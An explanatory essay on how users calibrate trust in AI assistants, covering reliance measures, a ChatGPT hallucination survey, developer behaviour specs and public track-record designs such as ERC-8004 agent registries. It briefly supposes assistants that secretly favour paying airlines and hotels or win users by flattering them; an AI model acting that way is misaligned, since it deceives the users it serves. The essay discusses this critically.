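# How people calibrate trust in AI assistants without public correction or reputation

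## What calibrated trust is and what a private conversation leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and do tasks for users through conversation. They are often right and sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones, so users have to keep deciding how far to believe them. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how often the assistant is right on the kind of question asked. Engineers and psychologists have studied calibration since at least the 1980s, mostly with machines in cockpits and control rooms. Assistants add another difficulty because most of their answers reach one person in private, and that person often asked because she did not know the answer.

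Someone writing Python code might want to copy a list of lists so that she can change the copy without affecting the original. She needs the `deepcopy` function. A plausible but wrong answer is the list's own `copy()` method, which copies only the outer list. The original and the copy still share the inner lists, so if she changes an entry inside one of them, the change appears in both.

Suppose a stranger gives her the wrong answer on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Another reader tries it on nested lists, votes it down and leaves a comment about the shared inner lists. Somebody else posts the `deepcopy` answer, which collects votes and moves to the top of the page. The author of the wrong answer loses a little reputation and may edit it. A programmer who arrives from a search engine two years later finds the bad advice, its low score, the comment and the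 better advice above it.

Now suppose an assistant gives her the same wrong answer in a private chat. (A current assistant would probably get this right, but the mistake is easy to follow.) Her code runs without an error message, and it passes if she tests it on a plain list of numbers. The fault surfaces weeks later in another part of the program, and she may never trace it back to the chat. If she does, she can tell the assistant, which will very likely apologise and offer `deepcopy`, but the next person who gets the same wrong advice won't see that correction.

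### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or pasting in the code. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust a machine but not switch it on because he has no time or because setting it up is more trouble than the job is worth.

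Both errors have a long history. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

What people say about their trust can differ a good deal from what they do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, available as a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but then revised their judgements by a similar amount on the advice of either. Other studies in the review found people who said they trusted a system but did not use it. So survey ratings of trust in ChatGPT are weak evidence of what people do with its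 answers.

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it. Many published findings about "trust" are therefore findings about reliance.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust above the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Setting a single level of trust once is not enough, as the following example shows.

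If an assistant is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, a user who asks equal numbers of each will get right answers 75% of the time on average. If she thinks every answer is 75% likely to be right, her trust matches the assistant's average accuracy, but it is 15 points too low on easy questions and 15 points too high on hard ones.

Whether this matters depends on what she does with her trust. Suppose checking an answer takes her two minutes and always reveals a mistake, while acting on a wrong answer means spending ten minutes fixing the result. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 20%. At 75% trust, she puts that chance at 25% for every answer, so she checks everything. Four ways of handling the 100 answers compare as follows.

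| What the user does | Answers checked | Wrong answers acted on | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Checks half, picked at random | 50 | 12.5 on average | 225 |
| Checks the hard half | 50 | 5 | 150 |

Knowing the average is enough for her to choose correctly between accepting everything and checking everything. To get to 150 minutes, she also has to know which questions are hard for the assistant, and those may not be the ones that look hard to her.

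Lee and See called the missing quality *resolution*, meaning how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, as in the example, where the range from 60% to 90% maps onto a single number. For someone reading an assistant's answers, resolution is how well her trust separates right answers from wrong ones. Their review also described trust as more or less *specific*, meaning it can apply to a whole system or to particular functions and moments. A lawyer who trusts an assistant to summarise a contract but not to find precedents has specific trust, even if she trusts it too much or too little on either task.

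Calibrated trust does not prevent every mistake. Even in the best row of the table, the user accepts five wrong answers. She knew that about one easy answer in ten would be wrong, and she took that risk because checking them all would have been more trouble than the mistakes.

### Overreliance, underreliance and telling answers apart

Those five answers raise a problem with the usual definition of overreliance, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives as accepting incorrect AI predictions. It defines underreliance as rejecting correct ones. Both are easy to count. According to a discussion of legal AI in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), measuring them for a given tool and task requires two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. By this count, the user who checks only the hard half has overrelied five times, although she could not have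 done better with what she knew.

A high acceptance rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a case in which users accept every suggestion from a very accurate system. They perform well, but they are only complying, and their results don't show that they could spot a bad suggestion.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition conflates following the AI too often or too rarely overall with following it on the wrong occasions. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own, since when the two agree, nobody can tell whose advice she took. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. She over-relies if she follows the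 AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would and under-relies if she follows it less often, so a single accepted mistake doesn't prove either.

The framework puts a price on each failure. It uses four scores:

- *B* is what the person actually achieves.
- *R* is what the ideal decision-maker achieves.
- *Rᵐ* is the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as this person does.
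- *R₀* is the better of two blunt policies, always following the AI and always following one's own judgement.

The difference *R − R₀*, written Δ, is the most that a person could gain by choosing case by case. Reliance loss, (*R − Rᵐ*)/Δ, is the share of that gain lost by following the AI at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss, (*Rᵐ − B*)/Δ, is the share lost by following it at that rate but on the wrong cases.

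The checking example fits this scheme if "check the answer" replaces "use my own answer" and minutes lost count as negative scores. Then *R* is −150, *R₀* is −200 and Δ is 50. The user who checks a random half accepts as many answers as the ideal user does, so her reliance loss is zero, but her discrimination loss is 75/50, or 1.5. She would save 25 minutes if she grew more sceptical of everything and checked all 100 answers, and 75 minutes if she still checked only half but picked the hard half. The user who accepts everything has a reliance loss of 2 and no discrimination loss, since he doesn't choose which answers to accept.

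Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They found no benefit from showing explanations of the AI's recommendations, and suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's recommendations on the wrong questions.

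That result comes from one task with a carefully matched AI, so it does not necessarily apply to every assistant. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. There, the AI beat the participants so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting human judgement. Resolution helps most when the assistant is unreliable on some questions and the user has a better alternative, such as her own knowledge or a source she can check.

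### Competence and aims

So far trust has meant expecting the answer to be right, but people also form views about whose interests an assistant serves. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants*, call these two kinds of trust competence and alignment, and apply both to the assistant and its developer. The authors worked at Google and Google DeepMind, which also develop assistants. In their example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access.

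This failure is harder to notice than a wrong answer. The flight exists, the price is accurate and the hotel is pleasant enough. She is unlikely to learn later that a better option was missing from the list, and she couldn't tell from a 90% success rate on travel questions either. She would have to know how the assistant ranks its options and who pays the developer. Manzini and colleagues note that developers know far more about this than users do. They ask for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside bodies with the power to inspect both.

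Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. They argue that trust between people depends on goodwill or a sense of commitment, and that because a machine has neither, people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be correct but reply that it does not change the psychology. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The reply seems enough for studying what users do. A user can be wrong about an assistant's aims, meaning what its developer built it to favour, whether or not it has feelings about her.

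### How communities produce signals about answers

People rarely judge a stranger's reliability from first-hand experience alone. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust before any direct contact, and note that people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Online communities have built some of these signals into their software.

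Votes on Stack Overflow sort the answers to a question and add up to a score, called reputation, for each contributor. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation*, a help page for the version sold to companies, calls the score "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". An upvote on an answer earns its author ten points. A downvote takes two points from the author and one from the voter. The site's co-founder explained in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) that the two-point penalty was meant less as a punishment than as a signal to other people about the answer. Authors can use the signal too. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (2009), a contributor valued a downvote because it might mean that he had got something wrong.

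The same contributor acknowledged that the scores are noisy. An answer with a few votes gets more readers and so more votes, and an answer with a negative score sometimes attracts sympathy votes from people who think it is not *that* bad. A high score is evidence that an answer works, but it also partly reflects how early the answer was posted.

On Wikipedia, a reader who spots a mistake can change the text itself. The next reader sees the new version, and the page's history keeps the old one. The correction affects the article more than the reputation of whoever made the mistake. Editors have public edit counts, but these measure activity rather than reliability, since fixing a comma and vandalizing a page can each add one.

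On the auction site eBay, each rating is attached to an individual user. In its early system, buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale and add a short comment, and each user's running total appeared beside their screen name. This let a buyer draw on the experience of hundreds of strangers. But unhappy buyers often kept quiet, sometimes for fear that the seller would rate them badly in return, and a seller with a ruined score could register again under a new name.

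### What a private chat has and lacks

Arrangements like these depend on the same three conditions. The party being judged needs a lasting identity, so that people can connect it to its past conduct. Someone has to collect feedback on that conduct and share it. And people have to use that feedback when they decide whom to believe or deal with.

An assistant in a private chat meets the identity condition only in name. OpenAI has used the name ChatGPT since November 2022 but has replaced the model behind it many times. This is somewhat like an eBay shop passing to new owners while keeping the same screen name and feedback score.

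Private chats mostly lack feedback that is collected and visible to other users. Users can often rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the rating goes to the company, and the next person who gets the same answer doesn't see it. On a forum, one competent stranger can correct a mistake for every later reader, whereas in private chats each user has to discover the mistake alone, even if thousands have received it.

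Feedback does guide later choices, since people return to assistants that have served them well. But they have only their own feedback, which covers only the mistakes they noticed, so the programmer with the shared lists may well remember that chat as a success.

Suppose a user of the 90/60 assistant notices every mistake on easy questions but only one in four on hard ones, because she knows less about them. On easy questions she sees a 10% error rate, which is correct. On hard questions the true error rate is 40%, but she again sees 10%. She reasonably concludes that the assistant is 90% reliable on both. This estimate is 30 points too high for hard questions, and more experience of the same kind will make her more confident in it.

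Conversations with assistants are not always private. Grok replies to people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can answer back, and users of any assistant can paste a reply into a forum or show it to a colleague. Researchers and companies also publish benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and outside groups publish audits. A careful user can learn a good deal from this public evidence about which assistant does better on, say, medical questions or code. But a published score describes performance across many questions and doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. The user usually lacks a correction attached to the answer she is reading, such as a note beside the `copy()` suggestion from someone who tried it on nested lists.

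## The view that experience and checkable answers are enough

Someone who thinks public reputation is unnecessary would say that users can check the answer themselves in most cases, as the programmer with the shared lists could have. She had no note from anyone who had tried the `copy()` suggestion, but she could have found the mistake in under a minute by copying a nested list, changing an entry in the copy and printing the original. On this view, people are already wary of bad sources, learn where a tool fails by using it, and can switch to a competitor. If the assistant also shows its sources and is honest about its doubts, they can judge each answer on its merits, whatever the assistant's record.

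### How people guard against bad information

The psychological part of this case comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that people could not rely on one another's word as heavily as they do without mental mechanisms for catching misinformation. It compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust the strangers around them, but they also track where everyone is heading and become more alert when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. This usually takes so little effort that they don't notice doing it.

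The ability to notice whether others are right appears early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and three-year-olds prefer to get information from people who have been right before.

Some experiments seem to show the opposite. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements about what Hopi words mean, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during a "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true, as if they had believed it at once and then missed the correction. Sperber and colleagues reply that it makes no difference to anyone that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If this is right, people are most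 careless about claims that make no difference to them.

Vigilance can apply to the source of a claim or to its content. A private chat gives the user little evidence about the source, so the case for doing without reputation depends heavily on judging content. That case is strongest for logical proofs, which a reader can accept even from someone she distrusts. Sperber and colleagues quote the philosopher Paul Grice on such arguments: "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

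They add that few claims are like this. A listener usually tests a claim against the background beliefs that come to mind as she interprets it. If Lucy mentions that Gil, a doctor, is only 22, a listener who knows how long medical training takes will suspect a mistake, but one who doesn't will let it pass. This is a problem for people who use AI assistants, because they often ask about subjects where they have few beliefs to test an answer against.

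Sperber and colleagues also have doubts about reputations, which supports the view that users can rely on their own experience. Gossip in a small group can draw on direct experience of the person, but on a larger scale people accept reputations they cannot assess, often just because everyone else does. Some reputations grow far beyond what anyone's own experience would support. A user who judges an assistant by how well it has served her has at least some evidence of her own.

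Sperber and colleagues' one technological example, Google, supports both learning from experience and relying on reputation. They write that people adopted Google because they saw it work, and that they presumably stay vigilant about the pages it finds. But Google's ranking is partly a public reputation system for web pages, because it counts links from other sites and gives more weight to links from important ones. People who learn from experience to trust Google therefore also benefit from other people's pooled judgements. The article dates from 2010 and is about communication between people, and Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

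### What users report after an invented answer

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) examines whether people adjust their trust in this way. Hallucinations are false but plausible statements from large language models, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. All but five were users, and 68% said they had encountered hallucinations.

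The researchers describe trust as a cycle with four phases, which they adapted from the German trust researcher Bernd Blöbaum:

1. The user has a goal.
2. She decides whether to trust the assistant with it.
3. She acts on that decision.
4. She evaluates the result and may adjust her trust for next time.

Many of the replies fit this pattern. About half the respondents (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Few stopped using the tool, but respondents became more selective about what they used it for. Half said they checked its output selectively, mainly when a mistake would matter. One said they had believed "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly, but had gradually stopped believing this.

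Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the cycle, meaning fast, unconscious judgements that an answer looks right or wrong. They see it as a plausibility filter for when checking is impossible or not worth the trouble. One participant followed their "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. But of those who had encountered hallucinations, only 5% said they had spotted them by intuition or common sense, while 58% mentioned poor content quality. The two may overlap, since noticing poor quality can itself be a quick judgement. Ryser and colleagues also warn that intuition can produce unwarranted confidence. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, so a plausibility filter will miss many of them.

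Other replies count against the view that experience is enough. Some participants had used the tool without learning that it invents things, and lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Another 14% could not tell whether they had ever seen a hallucination.

The self-reports are also weak evidence. In the survey, 38% said they always checked what ChatGPT told them, but some of them also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. A business survey the researchers cite found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI output. The researchers questioned each person only once and did not measure how accurate ChatGPT's answers were, so their results show that many people's trust changes after a bad experience, but not whether it changes to the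 right level.

### Switching to a competitor

Even if most users never check an assistant's answers, a careful minority might protect the rest. Users can easily switch assistants, and two-thirds of the people in the survey used a free version. A developer whose model invents court cases will lose the lawyers who look them up. If it fixes the model to win them back, the lawyers who don't check will benefit too.

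This works only if careful users notice the mistakes that matter to everyone else. Where nobody notices them, developers compete on what users can see, such as speed, fluency and a pleasant manner, and an assistant may gain customers by flattering them. The survey, which asked about ChatGPT only as an example of a language model, provides little evidence either way. A few participants had gone back to Google for some purposes, but that is weak evidence on whether people move from a less accurate assistant to a more accurate one.

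Competition does give users an easy check, since they can ask two assistants the same question. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models trained on much of the same text may well share a mistake. Sperber and colleagues point out that a widely shared belief deserves extra credit only if people reached it independently.

### Answers that come with their own evidence

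Some of what assistants produce can be checked much as a proof can. Code can come with a test, and a calculation can show its steps. An answer about tenancy law can link to the statute so the tenant can read the clause herself. She then has to trust the statute book instead of the assistant, which is an improvement, but she is still relying on a source with its own public reputation.

Users seem to want this. A fifth of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey suggested that assistants should consistently cite sources, and several asked for a confidence score. A well-calibrated score would be especially useful. If answers marked "70% sure" turned out right 70% of the time, the user would know the chance of error without checking anything. It takes experiments to show whether citations and scores deserve the trust people place in them, but developers do say they want their models to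 be honest about what they don't know.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". The reason given resembles an argument from reputation. Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all later ones.

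Askell and Carlsmith think people can reasonably depend on an AI without being able to verify what they learn from it, as they do with doctors and encyclopedias, if the AI is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to its reliability. They want human trust in AI to be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted", which is close to making calibrated trust an explicit aim. They write that this needs "a particular sort of epistemic ecosystem", which they ask Claude to help cultivate, and do not claim that private experience is enough to produce such trust.

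OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. An earlier version, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included the rules "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". It also included "Express uncertainty", but only as a guideline, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override guidelines. A company that built a product on the model may therefore have been able to stop it from expressing uncertainty.

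Users can learn from these documents what the developers are aiming for, and critics can hold the developers to those aims. The documents are not evidence of how often the models succeed. Anthropic says in its preface that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals.

### When checking pays

Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being wrong, and acting on an undetected error costs *L* minutes. A check takes *c* minutes and has a chance *d* of exposing an error if there is one. A user who accepts the answer unchecked loses *qL* minutes on average. If she checks, she spends *c* minutes for certain and still loses (1 − *d*)*qL* on average to errors that the check misses. Checking is worthwhile when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

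*d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

(This treats an exposed error as costing nothing to put right. If it does cost something, *L* should be the extra cost of finding out late.)

With *L* = 20 minutes, *d* = 0.8, *c* = 3 minutes and *q* = 0.1, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes. If *q* is 0.3, it saves 4.8 minutes on average and is worth doing. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*dL*), or 18.75%.

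One participant in the German and Swiss survey described a very similar rule in words. They were more likely to verify an answer the more a mistake would matter, the less they could judge the answer from existing knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. The first factor is *L*. The other two affect *q*, because an answer that seems right to a reader who knows enough to judge it is less likely to be wrong.

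Another participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This adjustment works quite well as a guide to action, since it leads to more checking when *L* is large, but it makes no sense as an estimate of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be true when more depends on it. Ryser and colleagues count this sort of adjustment as calibrating trust, but someone who has no idea how often ChatGPT is wrong could make it too.

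### How a user can learn the error rate

The inequality is hard to apply because the user needs *q* to decide whether to check, and she learns *q* mainly by checking. If she starts out believing that *q* is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, she won't check and may never find out. Over 100 answers she will lose 600 minutes on average, compared with 420 if she had checked them all. Someone who believes *q* is 0.3 when it is 0.1 checks everything, finds few errors and becomes less cautious. So experience corrects too much caution more readily than too much trust, at least among people who keep using the tool.

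Some mistakes are obvious without checking, such as a recipe with ten times too much salt. But the programmer with the shared lists ran into problems from her mistake weeks later and may not have known what caused them.

A defender of experience can reply that users rarely need to know *q* exactly. Suppose a user is sure only that *q* lies between 5% and 40%. With the same *d* and *c*, checking is worthwhile throughout that range if a mistake would lose her more than 75 minutes, and never worthwhile if it would lose her less than about nine. Between those limits the choice depends on *q*, so there she can check the answers that look odd to her. This helps when wrong answers tend to look odd, but she learns nothing about the error rate among the answers that look fine.

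For that she needs to spot-check answers picked at random. Suppose she checks 20, which takes an hour. She would expect to find about five errors if *q* is 0.3, and one or two if it is 0.1. The break-even rate corresponds to three errors, so she might decide to keep checking if she finds four or more. With that rule she would correctly keep checking about 74% of the time when *q* is 0.3, and needlessly about 7% of the time when it is 0.1. That is a decent result for an hour's work, and when *q* is 0.3 the checks are worth more than the hour they take.

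The weak point is *d*, because on a subject she barely understands, her checks might expose only a quarter of the errors, like those of the 90/60 assistant's user on hard questions. At *q* = 0.3 she would then find one or two errors in 20 checks and wrongly stop checking. Experimenters have directly tested whether people can pick out an unreliable assistant when nobody tells them the right answers. Even a competent checker would need a separate hour for each kind of question she asks, and might have to start again whenever the company replaces the model.

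## The view that assistants need public track records

An hour of spot checks gives a user a fair idea of whether an assistant is wrong 10% or 30% of the time on one kind of question, but telling 5% from 10% takes far longer. People who want public track records argue that a single user sees too few verified answers to judge a fairly good assistant, so they want users' findings pooled and made public.

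### What one user can learn and what a thousand can

Suppose a user has checked 20 answers and found at most one error. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the probability of a result this good is 0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 0.74. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the probability is 0.39. The result is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower error rate. If she began by thinking the two rates equally likely, she should now be about 65% confident in the lower one.

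The difference can affect whether she should check answers. If an undetected error loses her 50 minutes, and a three-minute check exposes 80% of errors, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 7.5%. She should therefore check every answer from the assistant with a 10% error rate and none from the one with a 5% rate. But to tell them apart with only a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, she would need nearly 300 verified answers, or about 15 hours of checking. The wrong choice wastes only about a minute per answer, so hardly anyone would do that much checking.

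A thousand users can distinguish the two error rates by contributing one verified answer each. In 1,000 answers, the expected number of errors is 50 at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one, with standard deviations, √(*np*(1 − *p*)), of about 7 and 9.5. A cut-off at 71 errors is about three standard deviations from both expected values, so using it would give the wrong rate about once in a thousand times.

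The more accurate an assistant is, the more answers an individual user has to check to estimate its error rate. To tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one, with the same 5% risk of confusing the two, a user would have to verify about 1,500 answers. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) note that if a system states a falsehood on one input in 1,000, estimating this rate takes at least thousands of inputs.

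The calculation assumes that the pooled answers are independent and alike. They are not independent if many users asked the same question, because an assistant that gets it wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. For example, the 1,000 answers might come from 20 questions asked 50 times each. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, the pool contains no more information than one user's 20 checks. Even if the correlation between answers to the same question is only 0.1, the variance of the error count is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times larger than it would be with independent answers. The standard deviations grow to about 17 and 23, and the pooled count favors the wrong rate about one time in ten.

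A pooled error rate is misleading unless every answer has the same chance of being wrong. If an assistant is wrong on 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and three-quarters of the pooled answers are to easy questions, the pooled error rate is 17.5%. That is too high for the easy questions and less than half the true rate for the hard ones. Record keepers therefore have to split the record by topic and by model. Selective reporting is harder to fix. If people mostly verify answers that look odd, or mostly report failures, a thousand reports are as biased as twenty. Whether even a clean record predicts the next answer is a separate, empirical question.

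Pooling also brings in people who know more. This may be the better argument for it, because a patient user can collect a large sample alone but still not recognise wrong answers in a field she doesn't know. The user who noticed only one in four errors on hard questions would keep seeing a 10% error rate however many answers she checked. A specialist would see the true 40%, and anyone who read the specialist's findings could use them.

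Competition does little about mistakes that users don't notice, and Evans and colleagues give a further reason not to rely on it. A truthful system raises general trust in what AI systems say, which also benefits people who never bought that system, so developers will tend to supply too little truthfulness. They compare the problem to corruption, since customers presumably prefer honest companies, yet in many countries the market has not eliminated bribery.

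Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that public argument also suffers. When debate moves from public venues into personalised chats, people have less common knowledge to argue from, and she expects collective error correction to weaken.

### Designs for a public record

"Public track record" can mean several different arrangements. The main ones are these:

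| Design | What it records | Who judges | Who sees it | What follows from a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A system's falsehoods in tests | A certifying body | Anyone who looks up the certificate | The system gets no certificate or loses it |
| Adjudication | Single statements that somebody has challenged | An adjudicating body | The public, as far as possible | Penalties or loss of the certificate |
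| Colleagues' experience | What colleagues did with the AI's advice, and the result | The colleagues | Others in the organisation | Users rely on the AI less |
| Public audits | Error rates and correction times | Independent evaluators | The public | Bad publicity, and consequences for confident errors |
| Trust-weighted votes | Upvotes | People the reader already trusts | Each reader, in a personal version | Fewer readers see the material |
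| Agent registries | Scores for AI agents | Almost any account holder | Anyone | Others may refuse to deal with the agent |

Evans and colleagues proposed both certification and adjudication. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. People can apply this standard without deciding what a system believes or intends.

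One of their procedures uses two scores. Human evaluators, perhaps with AI help, score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 using everything known by the time they judge it. A set of benchmark AI systems also scores it, with the resources a fair comparison allows. If both scores fall below a threshold, the statement is negligent. With a threshold of 0.2, the claim that `copy()` protects nested lists might get 0.02 from the evaluators and 0.05 from the benchmark systems, so it would be negligent. A claim disproved by news an hour later might get 0.1 from the evaluators but 0.7 from the benchmark systems, which did not have the news either, so it would be false but not negligent.

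Certifiers would test a whole system before release, but a developer could submit one model and deploy another. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical solution to this and suggest occasional audits, with developers losing their certificate if they are caught switching models. Adjudicators would instead rule on statements from real conversations, which may include failures that the tests missed. To keep costs down, software would judge most statements by predicting what a full investigation would find, and full investigations would be rare.

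Both bodies need evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues thought human experts could meet this standard on almost all questions, which was a safer assumption in 2021 than it is now. They expected that human experts would eventually fall short, and suggested that AI systems people already had reason to trust could then judge the others.

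A smaller design would show users how their colleagues fared with the same system. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) call this social transparency in *Expanding Explainability*. They tried it with 29 people who used or helped to build AI systems. Each participant played a salesperson whose AI tool recommended a price of $100 and explained which factors had produced it. After naming a price, the participant saw what three colleagues had done with the tool's advice, when and why, and whether they had made the sale. One of these colleagues was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

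Then 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence in the decision rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. One participant reported being "more confident in myself" while trusting the AI less.

The researchers invented both the scenario and the history, and there was no correct price, so nobody can say whether the participants moved towards a better answer. Their prices became much more alike (the standard deviation fell from $57.20 to $15.80), which could mean that they had learned something or were copying the director. The experiment does show that people will act on a short record of other people's experience even when they already have a technical explanation. This kind of record requires no changes to the model and, as *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) observes, does not depend on anyone being able to see inside the model.

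Bailey's proposal is for the general public. She wants independent evaluators to audit AI systems and publish how often the systems are wrong and how quickly their errors get corrected. The speed of correction matters because an assistant can repeat a wrong answer. If it gives the same bad advice to another 1,000 programmers each day, 2,000 will have received it if the fix takes two days, and about 60,000 if it takes two months. Bailey also wants companies held to account for wrong answers that their systems state with great certainty, but she does not specify a penalty.

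Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that near-term AI could make possible to help people work out what to trust. One of them, which Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* calls reliability tracking, would let users look up how an actor's past statements on a topic had turned out. Actors with bad records would carry warnings. Sorting the record by topic addresses part of the "alike" assumption. Another tool would put reader-rated notes on content across the whole internet. X already shows such notes on posts, and AI now writes some of the notes.

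In EigenKarma, a prototype voting system that volunteers built for online communities, a reader who upvotes someone begins to trust that person's votes, and a little of her trust passes on to the people they have upvoted. There is no overall score, so a million votes from strangers don't boost a post in her feed. The builders designed it for rating posts and people, but a pool of verdicts on assistants' answers could work the same way, so that a nurse would see mainly what other nurses had found.

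The last design in the table is already in use. ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries, launched on Ethereum in January 2026. It covers AI agents that buy and sell services with little human supervision, which are not quite the same as chat assistants. One registry gives each agent a lasting identity. A second lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operators attach a score, with tags for what it measures. A third is for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working deployment of this registry on the three blockchains studied.

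Their data run to 13 May 2026 and cover about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The scores were hard to compare because the standard doesn't fix a scale. Some reviewers who used the tag "review" seem to have scored out of 5 and others out of 100, and elsewhere people entered an agent's revenue in dollars as its score. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations and little activity.

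### Fake ratings

A pool of reports that can distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one is also a target for manipulation. Suppose the 10% assistant's record shows 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Its developer can lower the recorded rate to 5% by adding 1,000 invented reports of correct answers. Smearing a competitor takes far fewer reports. If the 5% assistant's record shows 50 errors in 1,000 answers, 56 invented errors would raise its rate to 10%. At the median fee for posting feedback on Base, which was $0.0027, the 1,000 favorable reports would cost $2.70 and the 56 unfavorable ones 15 cents.

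The ERC-8004 registry was even easier to manipulate, because it averaged scores and hardly limited their size. To move an agent with *n* ratings from a mean of *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker needs a single rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero. Capping each rating at 100 stops that attack, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average by submitting many high ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90, but the typical agent had so few ratings that it needed just one.

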